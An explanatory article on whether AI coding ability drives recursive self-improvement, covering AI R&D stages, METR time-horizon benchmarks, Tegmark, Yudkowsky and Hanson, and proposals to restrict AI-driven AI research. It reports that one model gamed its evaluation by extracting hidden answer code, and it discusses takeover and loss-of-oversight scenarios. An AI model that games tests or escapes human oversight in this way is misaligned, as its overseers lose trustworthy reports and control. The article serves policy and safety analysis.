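# AI coding ability and recursive self-improvement: does the one enable the other, and should code generation be restricted?

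## What recursive self-improvement is and where code enters it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. The idea is decades old. The mathematician I. J. Good, and later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a machine able to design better machines could set off very rapid growth in machine intelligence. But machines could contribute little to building their successors until language models could program. AI systems are software, so a system that writes good code can do some of the work of building the next one, and AI companies now use their own models in this way.

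People who worry about recursive self-improvement disagree about how to treat AI coding ability. Some have wanted developers to keep it out of AI systems altogether. More recent proposals would mostly restrict AI research done by AI, not ordinary programming, and some critics think both kinds of restriction are a mistake. Part of the disagreement is about how new models are made and how much of that work is programming.

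### How a language model comes to write code

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by having it predict each next fragment of enormous amounts of text and adjusting the parameters to make the right fragment more likely. Public text contains a great deal of code, so the model also learns some programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-3 could write simple programs from a written description, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. Much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. This method suits code because a computer can score a program automatically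 by running it against tests. It is poorly suited to choosing new research directions because success there is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. A coding agent is a model with tools to read files, run the code it writes, see the results and continue over many steps.

### The making of a new model

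The work of making a better model is called AI research and development (AI R&D). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: generating ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) uses six phases from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze, and communicate. Dividing the work into seven steps makes it easier to see which ones involve code.

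AI research begins with choosing a direction. A laboratory has more ideas than it can test, so somebody has to judge which are likely to work, and programming skill does little directly to improve that judgement. Even so, Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. At OpenAI, though, people still set the priorities, and in August 2026 high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that coding agents produced.

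Next the team designs the method. Suppose the idea is that a model would reason better if it saw more worked proofs late in its training. Someone must decide how many proofs to use, what to compare against, and which score would count as success. An agent can draft the specification, but it again takes judgement to decide whether the comparison would answer the question.

The third step, data, is largely coding work, though it also takes some compute (processing power). Programs fetch and filter the text, and models increasingly generate some of it, but deciding what makes a proof worth including is not coding work.

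The next step, writing the training and serving code, is entirely software engineering. Training code spreads one huge computation over many chips and has to keep them all busy. Serving code, also called inference code, runs the finished model for users.

The team can now run experiments, usually by training a small model with the change and another without it. Starting a small experiment may take a single command, but writing code faster doesn't reduce the chips or hours it then needs. The sixth step is reading the results. AI already draws the charts and looks for patterns across runs, but someone still has to decide whether a small gain is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model.

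Finally, the team merges the changes that worked into one design and launches the large training run. This step mainly takes compute and calendar time. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring such runs as tricky work that involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions. People still decide whether to scale up, pause or release.

By OpenAI's own estimates, agents do better at some research tasks that involve little coding than at writing certain kinds of code. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and only 25% in writing inference and serving code. For broader kinds of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* relays estimates of 69% for communication, 58% for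 analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The categories surely differ in difficulty, so the ranking may mostly reflect how little room for error there is in serving code. Still, "coding ability" covers a wide range of skills, and an agent can be useful in AI research through work that involves little new code.

How much AI research speeds up when programming gets faster depends on the other steps. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay of February 2026, assumes that much of AI research reduces to software engineering, such as finding optimisations in complex systems, testing experiments and building interfaces. OpenAI stresses that all the steps have to go right together and that a failure at any of them can hold up the entire loop. Both can be true, as a made-up example shows. Suppose programming takes half of a project's time and AI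 makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even infinitely fast programming would only double the project's speed. Any further speed-up would require AI to take over some of the judgement or make better use of the compute.

### Two things called RSI

RSI can be assisted or autonomous. In assisted RSI, people set the direction and check the work, and AI does part of it. In autonomous RSI, the AI runs the whole loop, from choosing a direction to launching its successor.

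Companies and critics use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean two different things. In September 2026, Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay found that some leading companies mean any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, while others mean AI that pursues the improvement fully autonomously. Their story in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, quotes an academic on each meaning. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In that broad sense, a kind of RSI is already old. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described an AI that designs the next version of itself, then the version after that, at a speed humans cannot match. He called building it "probably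 the worst idea in the history of humanity".

The companies' statements mix the two. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated. In its November report, OpenAI defined RSI as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, a definition that an ordinary coding assistant could meet. In the same report, OpenAI said it had no intention of pursuing "full RSI".

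Reports on the same evidence can therefore disagree mostly because they define RSI differently. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a study of how the AI company Anthropic uses its own models in research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defined RSI as an AI building its successor without any human intervention. It reported that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described a loop that can run with humans still involved. If a company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to AI, the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and brings forward the one after it. By that definition, 80,000 Hours thought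 Anthropic might already be on the cusp of RSI.

The choice of term matters for policy. A ban on assisted RSI would affect every engineer at an AI company who uses a coding assistant, while a ban on autonomous RSI would forbid something that none of the companies in the Associated Press story claims to have done. It is also not obvious when assisted RSI becomes autonomous. Anthropic, for example, counts Claude as "leading" a piece of research when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, which falls somewhere in between. Hyperdimensional predicts that the automation of AI research will happen gradually, mostly out of public view, and without one recognisable event.

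Neither form guarantees an intelligence explosion, in which each round of self-improvement would make the next one faster and capability would grow very rapidly. Hyperdimensional allows for both a modest outcome, in which familiar progress comes sooner, and a dramatic one that changes the nature of the technology.

### How fast coding ability has grown

In 2021 the state of the art was Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. Chen and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems. A typical problem was to write a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. They checked whether each answer worked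 by running about eight automatic tests per problem.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, where GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem it solved 70.2%. To estimate such figures, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs for a problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed the chance that a random draw of k programs contains at least one that works:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

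Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that every program in the draw fails. The score is the average over all problems.

The gain from repeated attempts depends on having a way to pick out the program that works. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to choose among 100 attempts. When they instead chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Being able to check programs easily already made a large difference in 2021, well before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a main way to improve models' coding ability.

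HumanEval's problems are too short to tell today's models apart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a measure with a higher ceiling. METR timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

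| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

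The first four rows come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a statistical mistake in March. The table uses an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the enlarged set and 109 days on the old one, so the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

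A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer to the project 12 hours, though a person who knows the code would often be quicker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this does not mean an agent works alone for 12 hours, or that it can do whatever a professional does in a day and a half. The tasks are also "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones.

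By 2026 the measure was running out of hard tasks. METR put 31 tasks at eight hours or more, but only 5 of them had been timed with people; the other times were estimates. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours and explains that measurement is difficult in this range because only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

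METR (2026) encountered a different problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated such runs, and METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

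METR responded with a new set of tests, published on 20 November 2026, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, and conclude that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

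Figures from inside the companies are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared task lengths at a stricter standard, 80% success. METR's chart put Mythos Preview at about four hours. From data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, Naam derived about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine at Google. Some of this gap depends on whose working time is measured, since Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may finish up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. That could account for most of the roughly fifteenfold difference between four hours and 16 minutes, though probably not all of it. The companies' figures seem more relevant to RSI because many of the tasks behind them involve building AI.

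## The case for not teaching AI systems to code

The simplest way to prevent recursive self-improvement, at least on paper, is never to give AI systems the skill it seems to need most. A short statement of this position appeared in TIME magazine in April 2023. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared the public response to advanced AI with the denial of an approaching asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*. He then summarised what he called the "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding an intelligence explosion as a list of things not to do with powerful AI:

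- Don't teach it to code, because this facilitates recursive self-improvement.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should know no more than its helpful work requires, and nothing about manipulating people or gaining power.
- Don't give it a public API (an interface through which other people's programs can use the model), so that malicious users can't build it into their own code.
- Don't start an arms race, because a race rewards speed over safety.

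Tegmark wrote that the AI industry had violated all of these rules and so had proved unable to regulate itself. He blamed the race rather than bad intentions. In his view, it made commercial and geopolitical pressure hard for company leaders to resist, and no company could pause alone.

Tegmark offered the list as evidence against self-regulation. He defended a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, but did not ask companies to remove coding ability from their existing models. He also did not name anyone who had held the coding rule before, so the case for it has to come mostly from the older theory it summarizes.

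It was also late to apply the rule in 2023, since OpenAI had presented Codex two years earlier. Language models pick up programming from ordinary public text, so keeping it out takes deliberate effort and has technical drawbacks. The word "teach" wrongly suggests that developers can simply leave it out.

### The theory behind the rule

I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is work of this kind, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

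Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not conclude that people should refrain from building one. But he wrote, in a line Tegmark quotes, that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step of Good's argument is true almost by definition, because a machine that beats every human at everything also beats every human at designing machines. We can infer little from this about a system that programs well but does other things badly, and programming has no special role in the argument. The idea that an AI might begin improving itself well before it surpassed people in general needs separate support.

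In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) used the name "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand and modify itself, with access to its own source code. He pointed out that people can think about their thoughts but can't inspect or edit their own neurons.

Yudkowsky also thought that people are poor programmers. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. He thought an AI could have something like a sense of sight for code, which might let it program better than people before it matched their general intelligence. This is the closest the older theory comes to a reason for singling out code.

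In Yudkowsky's account, seed AI differed from earlier kinds of progress because its gains would make the improver itself more intelligent. He called this strong self-improvement. Human culture was an example of weak self-improvement. It grows faster as it accumulates, because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but the brains doing the work stay about the same.

He expected this to happen in stages. At first the AI would be about as useful as an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Then it would improve a handful of its own components, too few to speed up the project noticeably. Later it might take over a significant portion of the programmers' work, while overall progress still came almost entirely from their creativity. After that, the AI and the programmers would make roughly the same kinds of improvements, with the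 programmers still better at it. Only then would the AI catch up with the programmers and overtake them. AI research in 2026 probably looks most like the third stage, with AI doing much of the work and people supplying most of the direction.

Later summaries omit this long middle period. *Seed AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry (prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues), defines a seed AI as one that recursively rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". Yudkowsky's original version is also more cautious about code. He warned that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of having a seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and that without considerable intelligence to start with, the system would remain an optimising compiler forever.

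### The argument in five steps

Tegmark's stated reason for the rule is four words long. With the help of Good and Yudkowsky, one can fill it in like this:

1. Making a better AI system is largely software work.
2. An AI system that can program can do part of that work.
3. A better system does the work better, so each system gives more help with the next.
4. As people drop out of the loop, it may come to run faster than they can oversee.
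5. A system that can't program can't do this work, so withholding the skill early breaks the loop before it gets going.

The first three steps, in a modest form, describe what AI companies already do. Tegmark's essay is most useful on the fourth. He grants that using today's technology to build next year's is nothing new, citing the long growth in computing power, but he considers it new that AI progress needs ever fewer people, and eventually none. Improvements that take human researchers years might then take weeks or hours. The only ultimate limit he recognises is the amount of computing that matter could in principle do, about 10³³ times more than the best systems of 2023. That limit is too remote to be reassuring, but it also doesn't indicate how fast AI would approach it.

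The policy depends on the fifth step, which has the least argument behind it. Tegmark wrote only that coding "facilitates" recursive self-improvement, which leaves open that the loop could run more slowly without it. The step also depends on timing, because a company that adopted the rule before AI could program would forgo a possible benefit, while one that adopted it afterwards would have to withdraw a tool that its own engineers rely on.

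### How language models change the argument

Yudkowsky was picturing a mind that could read the program it consisted of. A language model's abilities lie in its parameters, so a programmer couldn't find its knowledge of French or its skill at proofs in any line of code. The program that runs the model can be much the same whether the model is good or bad. A model that rewrote this program perfectly might run faster and more cheaply, but it wouldn't know anything new.

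To make AI more capable, a language model has to do roughly what human engineers do, such as writing training code and running experiments. The result is usually a successor with different parameters, so "self-improvement" is a slightly loose name for the process. An agent can also rewrite the tools and instructions around a model, which are ordinary software or text. This is closer to the older idea of a program that rewrites itself, though the unchanged model presumably limits how much the agent can gain.

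This difference makes the loop slower and easier to see. Each round of training takes time and a lot of hardware, which a company can in principle monitor or switch off. A program that rewrites itself on one computer would give the company fewer chances to do either.

Withholding code might not break the loop of recursive self-improvement. A model that couldn't program might still suggest research ideas, judge which looked promising, or interpret results, and a human engineer could write the code. But that engineer would have to understand what they were building. This check may be the best remaining argument for not teaching AI systems to code, even if it would only slow self-improvement.

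Tegmark responded to the objection that language models are unlikely to improve themselves rapidly. He wrote that Good never assumed the AI's design would stay the same. People increased their capacity to process information by inventing things like printing, universities and computers, he argued, rather than by growing bigger brains. Similarly, an AI might find a much better design than today's language models. Tegmark considered it obvious that such designs exist, since Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics after learning from far less data, and ran on only 12 watts.

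That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks language models set a permanent limit. But a better design may exist and still be hard to find. Tegmark's intelligence explosion also begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can learn and perform most human intellectual tasks, including AI development. Such a system needs good research judgement as well as programming skill. So his reply keeps an explosion possible, but it gives coding a smaller role in producing one.

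Tegmark was right to expect that some people would give AI this task if they could. The World Economic Forum's *Recursive Superintelligence* profiles a San Francisco company that says it aims for safe recursive self-improvement, through AI that increasingly takes on its own research and engineering. This aim isn't evidence that the company can succeed, but it does mean that a rule against teaching AI to code would have to bind developers who want recursive self-improvement as well as those who might cause it by accident.

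A fairly modest version of the argument still holds. AI that can program can help produce better AI, and that help can grow from one generation to the next. It is harder to defend the claims that a single program could rewrite itself privately and almost instantly, and that coding is the one point at which to stop it.

### Hanson's objection to a sudden takeoff

Tegmark had earlier told a much more dramatic version of the story in his book *Life 3.0*, which opens with a fictional small team launching an AI specialised in programming AI systems. The AI starts below human level at this task, but becomes superhuman at it after redesigning its software four times in five hours. Within three days it can read and write like a person and make world-class animated films to earn money. Over the following months it takes over the world, and no other team comes close to matching it.

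This story fits the coding rule better than the TIME essay does, because here programming comes first and the other abilities follow. In *Tegmark’s Book of Foom* ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff), the economist Robin Hanson found the story implausible. He thought it assumed a simple, undiscovered design that lets a computer become much more intelligent in general and then learn any particular skill with modest data and hardware. He saw little reason to believe such a design exists, because human students mostly learn specific things and struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later.

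Hanson also thought history was evidence against one team suddenly pulling far ahead. Technology has mostly improved gradually, and leading teams have usually had only modest leads. The nearest precedent he found for a sudden general ability was the human capacity to talk, reason and copy one another, and people then needed roughly a million years to take over. He accepted that a team with a fast enough way to grow could stay ahead, but argued that this doesn't make it likely that anyone will find one.

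Tegmark's book acknowledges a major controversy over fast takeoffs and also explores slower ones. He suspects that simpler designs exist, because evolution works under constraints that engineers don't share. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, he compared this to flight, saying it took a century longer to work out how birds fly than to build another kind of machine that flies faster. The analogy makes a simpler route to machine intelligence plausible, but it offers less support for a fast takeoff, since aircraft didn't improve themselves.

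Yudkowsky replied more directly to Hanson's general view. The two had debated in 2008 whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He argued that if Hanson were right, a single laboratory shouldn't pull far ahead, because adapting AI to any domain should require many components that other groups develop and sell. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than Hanson's view implied, and it had improved very fast. Yudkowsky allowed that DeepMind's lead might have come from Google's special chips, scarce expertise, or both.

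The Go example counts against the idea that rapid progress always needs many specialised parts, though Go is an unusually favourable case, with fixed rules and a clear winner at the end of every game. Yudkowsky conceded in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this rapid gain involved nothing he would consider seed AI. If AI can advance that quickly without rewriting its own code, a ban on coding would not address some of the danger.

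Experience with language models since then partly supports both sides. One general design has learned to translate, converse and program, which fits Tegmark's and Yudkowsky's views better than Hanson's. But it took enormous amounts of data and hardware, and several companies have stayed fairly close in capability, as Hanson would have expected. His objection looks strong against a takeover that starts with one team's five-hour experiment, but much weaker against a self-improvement loop that runs for months or years at several companies. Such a loop could still move faster than governments can respond.

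### Code that comes with a proof

By November 2025, Tegmark was proposing that AI write more code, as a route to safety. His talk, Tegmark (2025), *Provably Safe AI*, started from the worry that companies were racing to build superintelligence without knowing how to control it. He suggested that people use their most powerful neural networks to discover useful algorithms and knowledge and write these up as ordinary software, then deploy only the software, not the networks.

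The software would have to come with a mathematical proof. In what Tegmark calls vericoding, a person writes a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof can cover every case the specification allows, while ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody tries.

Nobody has to read the proof or the program, which may both be very long. A small separate program checks the proof, and Tegmark said that 300 lines of Python are enough for this. Finding a valid proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is comparatively easy. He gave the following success rates:

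| Task | What the person supplies | What the AI supplies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only | Specification and program | Proof | 96%, up from 68% a year earlier |
| Vericoding in Dafny | Specification | Program and proof | 82% |
| Vericoding in Rust | Specification | Program and proof | 44% |
| Vericoding in Lean | Specification | Program and proof | 27% |

Dafny, Rust and Lean are programming languages, and Lean is also widely used for checking mathematical proofs. Tegmark did not say in the talk how difficult the problems were, or whether they were the same in each language, so the figures don't show that one language is three times as good as another. He expected all the figures to rise soon. A failure here is also less worrying than elsewhere, because the checker should reject a faulty proof, leaving the user with no program rather than one that only appears to work.

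The harder problem is writing the specification. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification asks for the right thing. Writing one seems manageable for well-defined software such as the messaging app Signal, which Tegmark's team was working on verifying. It is much less clear how anyone would formally specify good medical advice. Tegmark conjectured that as neural networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into verified code. The whole plan depends on this conjecture, but he presented no evidence for it in the talk.

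Vericoding contradicts a literal reading of the 2023 rule, because it needs AI systems that are excellent programmers. If the conjecture is right, it works best with systems close to superintelligence. Tegmark may have changed his mind about coding, or he may never have held the rule as strictly as its wording suggests, since he introduced it as a summary of past wisdom. Still, both positions are meant to keep powerful AI from acting in ways that people can't check.

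The 2023 rule and Tegmark's later proposal, vericoding, are harder to reconcile inside an AI company. Vericoding controls what the company releases, but recursive self-improvement would happen before release. Verification would not catch the problem either, because an AI could write a training program, prove that it meets its specification, and use it to produce a new model whose behaviour nobody has specified. To keep the protection that the 2023 rule was meant to give, vericoding would need a separate limit on using AI systems to build their successors.

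## The case for restricting AI research by AI, not coding in general

Most recent proposals would let AI systems go on writing ordinary software and restrict only their use in developing more capable AI. Supporters disagree about where AI research begins and whether a rule should also bind human researchers.

### Why the line falls at AI research

Most code has little effect on how capable the next model will be. An agent that writes a payroll program or repairs a shop's website doesn't change its own parameters, and it does little to help its developer build a better model. A ban on all coding by AI would stop this work in order to restrict the much smaller amount of code that goes into AI research.

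The worry about AI research is that the systems it produces can do the next round of research. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research guesses that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest advances in AI. If AI systems reached that level, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers suggest that progress could become two to 20 times faster, and some of Davidson's own scenarios are more dramatic still. These forecasts vary widely, since two years of progress would take one year at double the speed, which governments might just about keep up with, but about five weeks at 20 times the speed.

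Davidson thinks the speed-up would come at the worst time, when the most extreme risks from AI are emerging and caution is most valuable. People would have less time to deal with any other risk from AI. They might also understand AI systems less well, because AI would be designing them and they are already hard to interpret.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute holds a similar but stronger view. In the Los Angeles Times story, he stressed that the work speeds up as AI takes over more of it. He took Anthropic's charts as a sign that its research is moving closer to full autonomy, and called the likely result "extremely scary". He objected to AI that designs its own successors, but did not ask for a ban on coding assistants.

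*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on speed. AI systems that do research inside a laboratory have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, much as a trusted employee does. An attacker who took over one of these systems could subtly influence later AI systems. A hijacked agent on a shop's website could also do serious harm, but it would be much less likely to affect later ones.

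Restricting only AI research is difficult because AI research and ordinary programming use the same skills, and sometimes the same code. An agent that finds a faster way to multiply large matrices for an engineering firm has also found something useful for training language models. A rule therefore has to distinguish the two by other criteria, such as the purpose of the work, the amount of human involvement, or the scale of the training run.

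### What the proposals would forbid

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that AI must never copy or improve itself, or create new AI systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists and governance experts. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed it in Beijing, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

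Assisted RSI could continue under this wording. An engineer who has an agent write training code, checks the code and starts the run has given both approval and assistance. It is less clear whether the wording allows a manager to approve a whole project and then read nothing until the new model is finished. The signatories did not say how closely a person has to be involved, and the rule's effect will depend mostly on that as AI takes over more of the work.

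*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the advocacy group ControlAI to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, is stricter. One of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". The blogger starship006 (2024) quotes the central rule, which would bar AI from "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". A coding assistant could still write "trivial functions" or fix typos, but a language model could not train itself by optimising its own parameters.

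The blogger doubted that anyone could apply this rule. He would call a function that tries out many training settings trivial because it is easy to write, although its whole purpose is to improve a model. Programmers also often let an assistant draft a function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, so it is hard to say when the time saved becomes a "major" contribution. AI companies would have a strong incentive to push for the loosest interpretation.

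In an online discussion of the plan, its authors replied that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than by human programmers, and argued that this leaves most harmless software alone. A commenter answered that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system is "found" in this sense. Both points seem right. The definition protects ordinary software, but a company that builds language models still wouldn't know how much help from a coding agent the rule allows.

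ControlAI later stated the rule more broadly. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposed that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems". The submission makes no exception for trivial help, so on a literal reading an agent could not fix a bug in training code. But the same document also gives a much narrower rule, listing "autonomous self-improvement" among the things a regulator should prohibit. ControlAI says in *The Direct Institutional Plan* that it has also drafted bills for the UK and the US.

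The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict AI research whether humans or AI did it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at everything. The coalition would ban very large training runs and research into better general-purpose AI, but people could keep using existing models, presumably including today's coding agents. The paper lists Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* among earlier proposals to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

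The coalition would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce this, it would locate the world's AI chips and keep any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in monitored facilities (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025).

Scher and colleagues regard the ban on research as regrettable but necessary, because better algorithms would defeat a limit on computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, then, matching what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today would take

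10²⁴ / 3ᵗ FLOP

This drops below 10²² once 3ᵗ exceeds 100, or after about 4.2 years. From then on, a developer could match a model trained at today's prohibited level in a run that nobody monitors. A single discovery can also bring much of this reduction at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

The research ban would be easier to verify while people still do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. If AI agents could do the same work, inspectors would have to find out what the agents were doing on chips the agreement permits. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want to stop early. They argue that once a model can substantially automate AI development,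 limits on training are no longer enough and governments must also control how people run existing models, which is more invasive.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more specific about what counts as research. It restricts work on better methods for creating frontier models, training methods for consumer hardware, and better AI chips. An international agency would classify such research as "controlled" or "banned". The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes techniques that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. An agent that only rewrote a model's instructions would therefore seem to fall outside this part of the ban, even if its changes made the model more useful.

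| Proposal | Main restriction | Who must comply | Threshold | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | AI may not copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | AI developers, under national rules | Registration above compute or capability levels, with no figures | Developers demonstrate safety; an international audit examines national rules |
| ControlAI | AI may not improve or develop other AI | Developers in the US, with international agreements to follow | None for the ban itself; a training licence from 10²⁵ FLOP | A licensing regulator; an expert board that can order shutdowns |
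| Scher and colleagues | No very large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Member states, which would put pressure on others | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval from 10²² | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers |
| If Anyone Builds It | As above, plus a ban on large runs that retrain existing models | Treaty members | As above, with 10²³ FLOP for retraining | Inspections, auditors inside high-risk organisations, tracking of researchers' jobs |

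Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could repeat that run without ControlAI's training licence, but MIRI's agreement, which sets a lower threshold, would forbid it.

MIRI's plan is also the hardest to adopt, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They see no political will for it yet and do not think one country could do much alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

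### What the companies have promised

AI companies have set their own thresholds for taking extra precautions, which they promise to follow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

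Safeguards during development are important because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), which is one level below the one that requires safeguards during development. Neither level prohibits a model that can code.

The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* describes one test for OpenAI's Critical threshold as a fivefold acceleration of progress between model generations, sustained for several months. It argues that the test would be met too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure is roughly right if "several" means seven, since seven months at five times the old pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. The post says Anthropic used a twofold threshold. Over the same seven months, that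 would allow 14 months' worth of progress.

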